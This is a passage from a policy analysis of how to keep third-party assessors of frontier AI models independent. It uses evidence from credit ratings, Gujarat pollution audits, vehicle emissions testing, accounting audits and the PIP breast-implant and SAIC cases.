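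Given the same rating policy, two competing agencies produce a worse outcome than one because issuers shop around. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) also finds that agencies inflate ratings more under competition than under monopoly. The economist Jacopo Bizzotto's results are more mixed. He finds that when agencies care little about their reputation, competition can lead issuers to put more effort into quality than a monopoly would. The case for a single certifier is therefore weakest where certifiers care least about their reputation, which may include frontier AI if mistakes rarely come to light.

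Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that every rating be made public. The EU's ban on submitting one application to several notified bodies has a similar purpose. A frontier rule could require a developer to disclose every assessor it approached and every result it received. Payment in advance would stop the developer from withholding this year's fee, but the assessor would still worry about losing next year's contract.

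### An assessor with three to six possible clients

The protection DeAngelo describes depends on having many clients, which a specialist in frontier models cannot have. Suppose exposure would destroy the assessor, so L is the value of all its future business. Suppose also that a client always leaves after a bad report. Honesty is then more profitable only if that client's share of the business is smaller than p, the chance of exposure. If p is 10%, the assessor needs more than ten clients of equal size.

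The chance of exposure would have to exceed about 17% with six equal clients and 33% with three. For the assessor in the earlier example, which still got 57% of its income from Lab A after giving up its advisory work, the chance would have to exceed 57% if its profits are proportional to its income.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because they include the loss of only one client after an unfavorable report. In such a small market, every developer will hear about a failed assessment. If Labs B and C avoid an assessor that was strict with Lab A, R approaches the value of the assessor's whole business, and only near-certain exposure would keep the assessor honest. Exposure could also do the assessor less harm than in the model, since the remaining developers may not mind a reputation for leniency.

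A large testing group could spread the risk across other industries, but the managers of its AI unit would still depend on a few developers. Those managers would write the reports, so the group would have a problem similar to that of accounting firms with local offices.

A shortage of assessors can remove one reason to yield to clients. If the law requires an assessment and only one licensed assessor exists, the developer cannot switch to another, and q falls to zero. The assessor would then have little reason to issue a false pass to keep the client. But L also falls, because the government would hesitate to revoke the only licence. The assessor might still do superficial work to save money, or soften a report in return for easier access.

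### Competing licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and require developers to pay for their oversight. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes the version behind recent IVO legislation. The government sets the safety outcomes, and licensed organisations compete to verify them. Competition should reward those that find better tests, and they can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law.

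In the model, competition raises q because an unhappy developer has more alternatives, while the licence raises L. The design works only if the government can detect lenient verifiers often enough for L to matter. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil (2026) doubts that it can, because private verifiers are used to make up for the government's lack of expertise, and the government would need much of that expertise to second-guess their technical judgements.

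This objection is serious but probably overstated, because checking some assessments takes fewer people than doing all of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, six very large developers would generate at least 12 IVO reports a year. A public team that repeated a quarter of them would do at least three assessments a year, so it could be small, though it would need to be very good. If the team reliably caught false passes and the verifiers could not predict which reports it would choose, p would be at least 25%.

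In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many, and accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than the mandatory verification it wants for catastrophic risks.

### Insurance with the insurer's own capital at risk

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurers do the verifying. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the danger, and lose the client to a cheaper rival if it overestimated it. The insurer could hire an independent assessor, which would answer to a company that loses money if the assessment is wrong. In the model, the insurer pays whenever the insured developer is liable for harm, whether or not anyone proves that the insurer issued a false pass.

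Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. The insurers wanted to know which electrical equipment could cause fires. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this arrangement still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might injure, so they want serious tests. A cyberattack by a frontier model could harm people who never bought or used the model, so customers would put less pressure on the developer to prevent such an attack.

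The weakness is that an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion in capital covers a developer that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to lose only $2 million, and competition will push its price towards the smaller figure. Weil concedes that for the worst risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep these risks under public oversight, require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. He also argues that many precautions, such as better containment during tests, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses.

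Catastrophe bonds could put more money at risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes a scheme in which investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurs. The money is available when needed, but only up to the amount of the bond.

Insurance also makes the developer less careful, since someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the insurer's monitoring outweighs this effect. He notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging those customers to hide information. For frontier AI, he recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks and a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would bar developers from using pure captives, insurers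 owned by the company they insure. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk but states that it did not fund the research.

Trout's single insurer is consistent with Strausz's single certifier. A post at the Institute for Law & AI gives another reason to have a single insurer. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from it than any one homeowner does. A mutual of frontier developers would have a similar interest in each member's safety. Developers who share liability for each other's catastrophes also have a reason to monitor one another (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

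But a mutual insurer would be owned by the companies it assesses, which a rule copied from Article 31 would forbid. The members would be strict about each other's unusual risks but might still agree to overlook the risks they all take. The insurer would need outside directors or a public body to check its assessments.

Insurers may also lack the information to do the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such claims. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, three insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.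 An insurance mandate would also have to get insurers to offer cover.

### The chance of exposure, and honest mistakes

Nobody knows p, the chance that a false pass comes to light, for frontier assessments, and which rules are worth having depends on it. In the original example, L must exceed $10 million if p is 50%, but $500 million if p is 1%. The threat of losing a licence might be enough if p is 50%. If p is 1%, no specialist assessor could pay a large enough penalty, so the only dependable remedy is to reduce q or R.

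Researchers can vary q in an experiment, as they did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but they cannot measure p in the same way for catastrophic risks. A model that an assessor wrongly passed may cause no harm for years, or another safeguard may prevent the harm, and either way the mistake stays hidden.

The model also assumes that the assessor already knows the truth, so all four of its terms concern the decision to report it. DeAngelo defined audit quality more broadly, as the probability that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. An assessor may fail to discover a problem because its staff trained at the same developers, use the same tests and share the same assumptions about which dangers are realistic.

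Suppose a developer's engineers believe that a model is safe if it refuses dangerous requests, and the assessor's staff learned the same approach when they worked for that developer. They may not check whether the model behaves differently when it acts over several days without supervision. They would sincerely believe the model deserved to pass, so cutting q to zero would not change their decision. A larger penalty would change it only if it made them look harder. A second team with a different background might notice the gap, but no one can reliably measure how much a shared outlook distorts assessments, or how different the second team would have to be.

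## Experiments and statistics on who picks and pays the assessor

The most direct evidence on client pressure comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. Most other studies compare existing markets, so factors other than the payment arrangement may explain part of their results. None of them covers notified bodies or frontier models.

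### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who measures its emissions in three seasons. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), auditors already had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

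These rules did not stop plants from buying favourable reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, some auditors were probably making up readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 under a reformed system for two years and left 240 under the usual one. They assigned each reformed plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on surprise visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the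 least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported 7% of dust readings from boiler chimneys as above the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings |
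|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant. The improvement therefore came mainly from auditors changing their behaviour rather than from better auditors joining the scheme.

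The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the other plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary. The reduction came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, which falls to 0.14 if the most extreme 0.5% of readings are capped.

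The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It seldom closed plants slightly over the limit, but when it acted on readings above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time. An honest report changed a plant's behaviour when the plant expected the regulator to act on it, and the same is likely true of a frontier developer.

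### Why no single change gets the credit

Every plant in the reformed group received all the changes, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. Isolating the effect of random assignment would have required another group of plants with that change alone, and the sample of 473 plants was too small to add one.

In the model from the previous section, random assignment and central payment lower q, the chance that an auditor loses a client by reporting honestly. Repeat measurements raise p, the chance of exposure, and higher fees raise L, because an auditor has more to lose if the regulator removes it. The accuracy bonus adds a reward for honesty that the model does not include.

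The changes also depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some repeat measurements. And if the fixed fee were too low, an assigned auditor could not afford to do the work.

Auditors reported more pollution at the reformed plants from the start, before the bonus existed, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. Reported pollution rose another 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly choose who could earn it.

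The experiment therefore does not prove that public selection is enough. When the European Commission picks the notified body for a developer's biometric system, it adopts only one of the Gujarat changes, since the developer still pays and the AI Act does not require anyone to repeat the tests. A US agency that hires an assessor both selects and pays it, which is closer to the experiment, but subpart 9.5, the US conflict rule, does not require repeat tests or a bonus for accuracy.

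### Copying the reform for frontier models

The finding most likely to carry over to AI assessment is that the same firm reports differently depending on who chooses it, pays it and checks its work. The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, apart from day-to-day variation, but two teams trying to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent may get different results because one is more skilled or has more time. If their pay depended on agreement, one team could lose money for finding a danger that the other missed.

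Repeat tests would work best with fixed questions, automatic scoring and an unchanged version of the model. In open-ended tests, a second team can confirm a reported failure by reproducing it, but finding no failure doesn't confirm a pass, because both teams may have overlooked the same problem.

Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in the second. Frontier testing may have only two or three qualified assessors, so random assignment would sometimes give a developer the assessor it wanted. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit frontier assessors. They also warn that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors, which a two-year experiment could easily miss.

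### Bias without a regular client

An assessor may favour whoever hired it even when it has no established client to lose. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and randomly led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

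The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that the experts had agreed to do the paid work in exchange for a two-day training workshop. Each expert assessed four offenders with two standard tools for predicting future crimes. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them rated the offenders as more dangerous than did experts who thought they were working for the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the difference was much larger on the more subjective tool.

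The experts may have hoped for more work, so the experiment does not fully rule out a financial motive. But they had no long relationship to protect, and the bias appeared within a single assignment. Many probably did not notice it. Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that "nobody thinks they're the hired gun".

A frontier assessor has little room for this kind of bias when it counts correct answers on a fixed test, but much more when it decides whether a developer's safeguards are adequate or whether a worrying result was a fluke. Agreeing on the scoring rules before the test would help, as would having a second person score the results without knowing which company built the model.

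Random assignment might not be enough if the assessor still thinks of the developer as its client. A government could instead tell assessors that they work for the public, though they might then lean towards the answer the government wants. The experiment took place in an adversarial setting, where experts know that each side wants a different result. The bias could be weaker in frontier testing, but it would be harder to spot because there is usually no opposing expert to challenge the report.

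### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit-rating agencies once charged investors instead of the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched to charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment models. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark to test whether S&P's ratings changed when it switched.

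S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while it charged investors. After it began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase occurred only for bonds that involved a greater conflict of interest, where the expected fee was higher or the issuer was less creditworthy. If S&P had become more optimistic about the economy, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

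A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, tested a similar explanation against later defaults. Companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors also demanded a discount on these companies' bonds, so they seem to have partly recognized that the ratings were too high.

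The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that ratings provide a stronger and less biased signal when issuers pay for them than when investors or governments do. Its evidence includes the 2008–2009 financial crisis, when lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years, even in the troubled mortgage markets.

This shows that the agencies ranked securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too high. Such ratings can help an investor choose between two bonds, but a regulator that wants to know whether a frontier model is safe enough to release needs an accurate measure of its safety, not just a correct ranking. Every model could pass a lenient test even if the safest one got the best score.

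Changing who pays may also replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020), an unpublished draft, found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors want high ratings for these bonds because regulators then let them hold less capital against possible losses. A frontier AI assessor paid by a government could likewise favor the results that government wants, so the government should not be able to suppress an unwelcome report.

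Ownership can have a similar effect. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when the issuers were important holdings of these two shareholders. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment.

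Article 31 of the AI Act does not mention investment funds, so a rule for frontier AI assessors copied from it would probably allow a fund to own part of both a developer and its assessor.

### Competition among vehicle testers

New York licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing, which averaged 93%, by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. At the lower figure, each nearby rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

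The effect is small, but other comparisons suggest that it reflects pressure from customers. At facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby garages. The effect was also close to zero for cars from 2001 onwards, for which stricter test rules made it harder to hide a fault. New garages, which still had to win customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

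To enforce its rules, the state carried out nearly 7,000 inspections in 2010, some of them undercover, and visited every garage at least once. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The threat of losing a licence may have limited cheating, but garages still responded to competition.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, argue that the New York effect is small because most garages there already had many competitors. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test vehicles in each area. About half of the more than 50 markets had only one company. They used over 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old to see what happened when the government let another company in.

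A new competitor raised the overall inspection pass rate at existing companies by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions tests rose from 90% to about 95%, so companies failed about half as many cars as before. Nearby monitoring stations recorded about 20% more air pollution. The largest change came when a monopoly gained its first competitor. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because companies were already building a reputation for easy tests.

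This result fits Strausz's theory that a single certifier can be more honest than two, although the mechanism is simpler. Drivers who have only one place to get their car tested cannot respond to a fail by going elsewhere.

Chile can also replace a bad monopolist, because companies compete for the concession when it comes up for renewal and the technology is fairly standard. A government with only one competent frontier assessor could not replace it. Barahona and colleagues also suggest allowing several companies but assigning each driver to one of them, with a charge for switching. A frontier version could assign each developer an assessor for several years and require official permission to change.

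In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its vehicle emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. They also found a sharp break in the distribution of results at the limit, similar to the clustering in Gujarat. Researchers can see these patterns because the tests produce thousands of numbers. They could not see such a pattern in a handful of frontier AI reports a year, each with different tests and a written judgement, even if assessors were skewing their conclusions.

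### Factory audits and returning auditors

Large companies often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers, but sometimes the supplier pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did.

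Audit teams also reported fewer violations when someone on the team had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that a returning auditor may develop a cosy relationship with the managers or keep looking for the problems she found last time. Teams that were less experienced, less trained or all male also reported fewer violations. These findings concern the people who do the audits, and a rule about their firm's ownership or clients might not affect them.

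The study counts the violations that auditors reported, because the actual number is unknown. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might run safer factories, and a factory might have fewer problems on a second visit because it fixed those from the first. The study therefore supports the Gujarat findings but is weaker evidence of dishonesty than they are.

Frontier testing also has no answer key to check findings against. If Lab A's regular assessor finds fewer dangers each year, the lab's safeguards may have improved, or the assessor may have become too comfortable with the lab. A regulator could learn more by adding a new person to the experienced team each year and comparing her findings with the team's. The team would still include people who know how the model works.

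### Consulting income and the case for a ban

The dispute over auditors of company accounts is the most directly relevant to a consultancy ban. Since 2001, US listed companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors for audits and for other services, which gave researchers the data to look for a link between those fees and audit quality.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors made larger discretionary adjustments to their earnings and were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. But after controlling better for companies' performance, *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) found no systematic evidence that these purchases weakened audits.

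Studies using other measures also cast doubt on the idea that non-audit fees make auditors less independent. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors with larger non-audit fees were no less likely to warn that a company in financial distress might not survive.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, examined companies that later had to correct their accounts. They found no clear link between these corrections and fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit work, the services where an auditor is most likely to review its own work. Companies that bought more tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, while some unspecified services were associated with more.

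None of these studies randomly assigned companies to buy advice. A company with complicated or troubled finances may need more advice and also have more accounting problems. An auditor who knows the client's taxes may also do a better audit. Corrections show only mistakes that somebody discovered, and an auditor who designed a faulty system might be the least likely to notice the fault, so self-review could do harm that these data don't show.

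Evidence from other industries supports a ban more strongly. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) found that Indian rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies that also paid them for other services. These companies defaulted more often than others with the same rating, which makes it hard to argue that the higher ratings came from knowing these clients better.

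New York's garages also serviced and repaired cars. A test cost $11 or about $27, while servicing and repairing a typical older car could bring in more than $2,000 a year. Bennett and colleagues found that drivers were 11% less likely to return the following year to a garage that had failed their car. A garage therefore had an incentive to be lenient on the test to keep the repair business. A frontier assessor that sells a developer cheap tests and expensive advice would have the same incentive.

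The case for a consultancy ban is therefore plausible but less certain than the case for changing who selects and pays the assessor. The ban would be most useful where an assessor earns much more from advice than from testing, or would have to judge its own design.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already limits consulting by auditors of technology companies. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors, who are not notified bodies, check whether the platform meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates.

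An auditor must not have provided the platform, or companies connected to it, with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to provide them for 12 months afterwards. Because the audits are annual, an auditor cannot sell a client these services for as long as it keeps auditing that client. It can still sell the client unrelated services, so the client's total spending can remain large enough to matter to the auditor.

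This rule would be stricter on timing than a frontier rule copied from Article 31, which would cover only current activities. An assessor that had advised a developer on its safety framework would have to wait a year before testing against it, and could not expect a new advisory contract right after delivering a favourable report. The Digital Services Act also forbids fees that depend on the audit's result.

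An organisation may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than 10 consecutive years. The first platforms came under these duties in 2023, so the limit cannot force a change before 2033. Ten years is much longer than Gujarat's three-year limit, which did not prevent widespread false reports. Short and colleagues' results suggest replacing individual auditors from time to time, but a limit on the organisation allows the same people to audit a platform for a decade.

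The Act does not change who chooses and pays the auditor, and it applies the same independence rules to every large platform, so researchers have no comparable group of platforms with publicly assigned auditors. They could compare auditors' conclusions with the Commission's own findings about the same platform and period to see whether auditors missed breaches that officials later established. But the Commission investigates only some platforms and duties, so many of the auditors' favourable conclusions would remain unchecked even if the two agreed wherever they could be compared.

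## Cases in which product and safety assessors failed

Courts and public inquiries have reconstructed in detail how assessors failed in cases involving a breast implant, a nuclear advisory contract, an airliner and the cladding of a tower block. Statistics can show that paid assessors tend to be lenient, but seldom how a particular unsafe product was approved. Each case had a different independence arrangement. None involved AI, and only the breast implants came before a notified body, so any lesson for frontier models is an analogy.

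### Breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German certification group TÜV Rheinland as the notified body for its silicone breast implants. The independence rule in the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices barred a notified body from designing, making, supplying or using the devices it inspected. It also required the body to be free of financial pressure, and prohibited tying its staff's pay to the number or results of their inspections. The last two requirements were stricter than those in Article 31 of the AI Act. But the manufacturer normally chose and paid the notified body, as under the AI Act.

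TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved the implants' design, which specified a gel from the supplier NuSil. But since October 2002, PIP had been filling many implants with an industrial gel that, according to Medical Xpress (2017), was seven times cheaper than medical-grade gel.

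Le Quotidien du Médecin reports 13 TÜV checks at PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach. PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010. The French health products agency discovered the substitution when it inspected the company in March 2010. Health authorities then advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation, and its founder later received a four-year prison sentence.

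PIP's employees hid the unauthorised gel whenever they knew an audit was coming, and they deleted purchases of it from the company's computer records. But they did not falsify the figures for NuSil gel, which showed that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, treated this as an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during those years. The appeal court had found that a surprise visit would have exposed the fraud, and that asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed it.

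Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left the conditions for claiming damages to national law.

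This standard gives a notified body little reason to look for evidence, because finding some adds to its duties. TÜV lost in court in France largely because its auditors had already looked at the records that contained the warning.

Courts in different countries reached opposite conclusions about the same certificates. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim, as DW reported in *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017). TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, and dismissals by courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain.

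Even the French courts disagreed with one another. In January 2017 a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay provisional compensation of €3,000 to each of 20,000 women. The Cour d'appel (2021) in Aix-en-Provence confirmed that TÜV was liable, admitting the claims of 13,456 people and rejecting those of 6,205. Three months later the Paris appeal court also found a breach but limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The Versailles appeal court found no breach and held that TÜV had known of nothing to suggest that the implants failed to comply (quoted in TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*).

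In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It overturned the damages order because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible for certified implants from April 2001 onwards, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and TÜV should have noticed the missing purchases at the November 2004 audit. The question of damages went to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections or inspections that the facts called for.

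On 29 January 2026, almost 16 years after the fraud was discovered, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay final compensation to 371 women. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports that their lawyer put the individual amounts at €6,000 to €47,000 and expected more such rulings over the next two years. Article 31 of the AI Act relies partly on liability insurance to make notified bodies careful, but the PIP litigation suggests that this incentive can be slow and hard to predict.

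TÜV's defence is that PIP deceived it too. The French criminal courts accepted this and convicted PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) adds that TÜV's role was to verify PIP's procedures and that the rules did not require it to test finished implants. TÜV also argued in court that the implants' reported rupture rate, around 0.04%, matched that of other makers until late 2009.

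TÜV argued that to notice the missing gel, an auditor would have had to pick out one material from among many and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. That would be a good reason for missing a 10% shortfall, but it is less convincing for a year with no gel purchases.

A stricter ban on business ties would probably not have prevented the fraud. The French judgment does not suggest that TÜV designed the implants, owned part of PIP or advised it on the product. The nearest thing to a conflict involved TÜV's French subsidiary, whose staff took part in the audits. The medical journal Prescrire reports that the subsidiary also handled financial relations with PIP. Separating these tasks would be sensible, but it would not have required anyone to compare PIP's purchases with its production. TÜV may have been less curious because PIP was a paying client, though the judgment makes no such finding.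 PIP could have fooled a publicly appointed auditor in the same way if that auditor had announced every visit.

A frontier assessor would have the same difficulty if it announced its tests in advance and relied on the developer's documents. The developer could supply a version of the model with stronger safeguards than customers get, or leave a training run out of its documents. The assessor could do an equivalent of the gel check by comparing the developer's list of training runs with records of the computing power the developer used, and by testing the public version without warning.

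### Stricter medical-device rules and fewer notified bodies

The PIP case heavily influenced the revision of EU medical-device law, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In September 2013, before the new law was in place, the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit each manufacturer without notice at least once every three years. It also required joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in examining a notified body. Joint assessments made it harder for a government to be lenient with its own country's certifiers.

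The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made surprise audits a legal duty. A notified body must audit each manufacturer without notice at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices. Lead auditors should not normally attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. These duties add to the stricter conditions in Annex VII on former employees and sister companies.

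Surprise audits would have made PIP's method much riskier, because its employees needed notice to hide the gel. The fraud lasted more than seven years, so with one surprise visit every five years, at least one would have taken place during it. In terms of the earlier model, the reform raises the chance of exposure, but manufacturers can still choose and replace their notified body, so the pressure to keep the client remains.

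The stricter checks also reduced the number of certifiers. The EU had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices before the reforms and fewer than 60 several years later. Those that wanted to continue then had to apply for a new designation under the 2017 Regulation. Only about 20 had received one when it took effect in May 2021, and about 50 had by 2025.

Part of this decline was welcome, since joint assessments were meant to remove weak certifiers. But manufacturers needed new certificates for products they already sold. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new Regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. In March 2023, fearing device shortages, the EU extended the deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. Many products certified under the old rules could therefore stay on the market years longer than lawmakers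 had intended.

Independence rules caused only part of the delays. The Regulation also requires more clinical evidence and more specialised staff, and it extends notified-body assessment to products that previously did not need it. No one has separated the effect of the independence rules from the effects of these other changes.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the Regulation by replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews and letting notified bodies carry out more audits remotely. Remote audits save time and travel, and may be good enough for a manufacturer with a long record of compliance. But they would have been a poor way to catch PIP, which controlled what the auditors saw.

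A frontier AI rule modelled on the notified-body system could run into this problem sooner, because it would start with far fewer qualified assessors. If assessment became compulsory before there were enough of them, the legislature would have to delay the rule or accept weaker candidates. A developer that releases several models a year could not wait as long as medical-device manufacturers have, so it would press hard for one or the other.

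### SAIC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large US contractor, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on standards for recycling and reusing radioactive materials. The NRC chose and paid SAIC, and relied on its technical judgement much as an agency would rely on a contractor that tests AI models, although SAIC did not certify products and so was not strictly an assessor. The contracts, from 1992 and 1999, required SAIC to disclose any organizational conflicts of interest.

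The government later alleged that SAIC had kept five actual or potential conflicts from the NRC. *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, a 2013 court opinion, describes one of them. In 1997 the Department of Energy hired British Nuclear Fuels to decontaminate buildings at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and British Nuclear Fuels hired SAIC as a subcontractor. The project involved recycling radioactive materials that would become subject to NRC rules after leaving the site. SAIC was therefore advising on rules that could affect a project it was paid to work on, a plain case of possible impaired objectivity.

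The government sued SAIC in 2004 under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly submits false claims for payment. It argued that SAIC had implied, by sending invoices, that it was meeting its conflict-of-interest obligations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2009) records that a jury found SAIC liable for false claims and breach of contract. The judgment was about $6.5 million, including only $78 for breach of contract.

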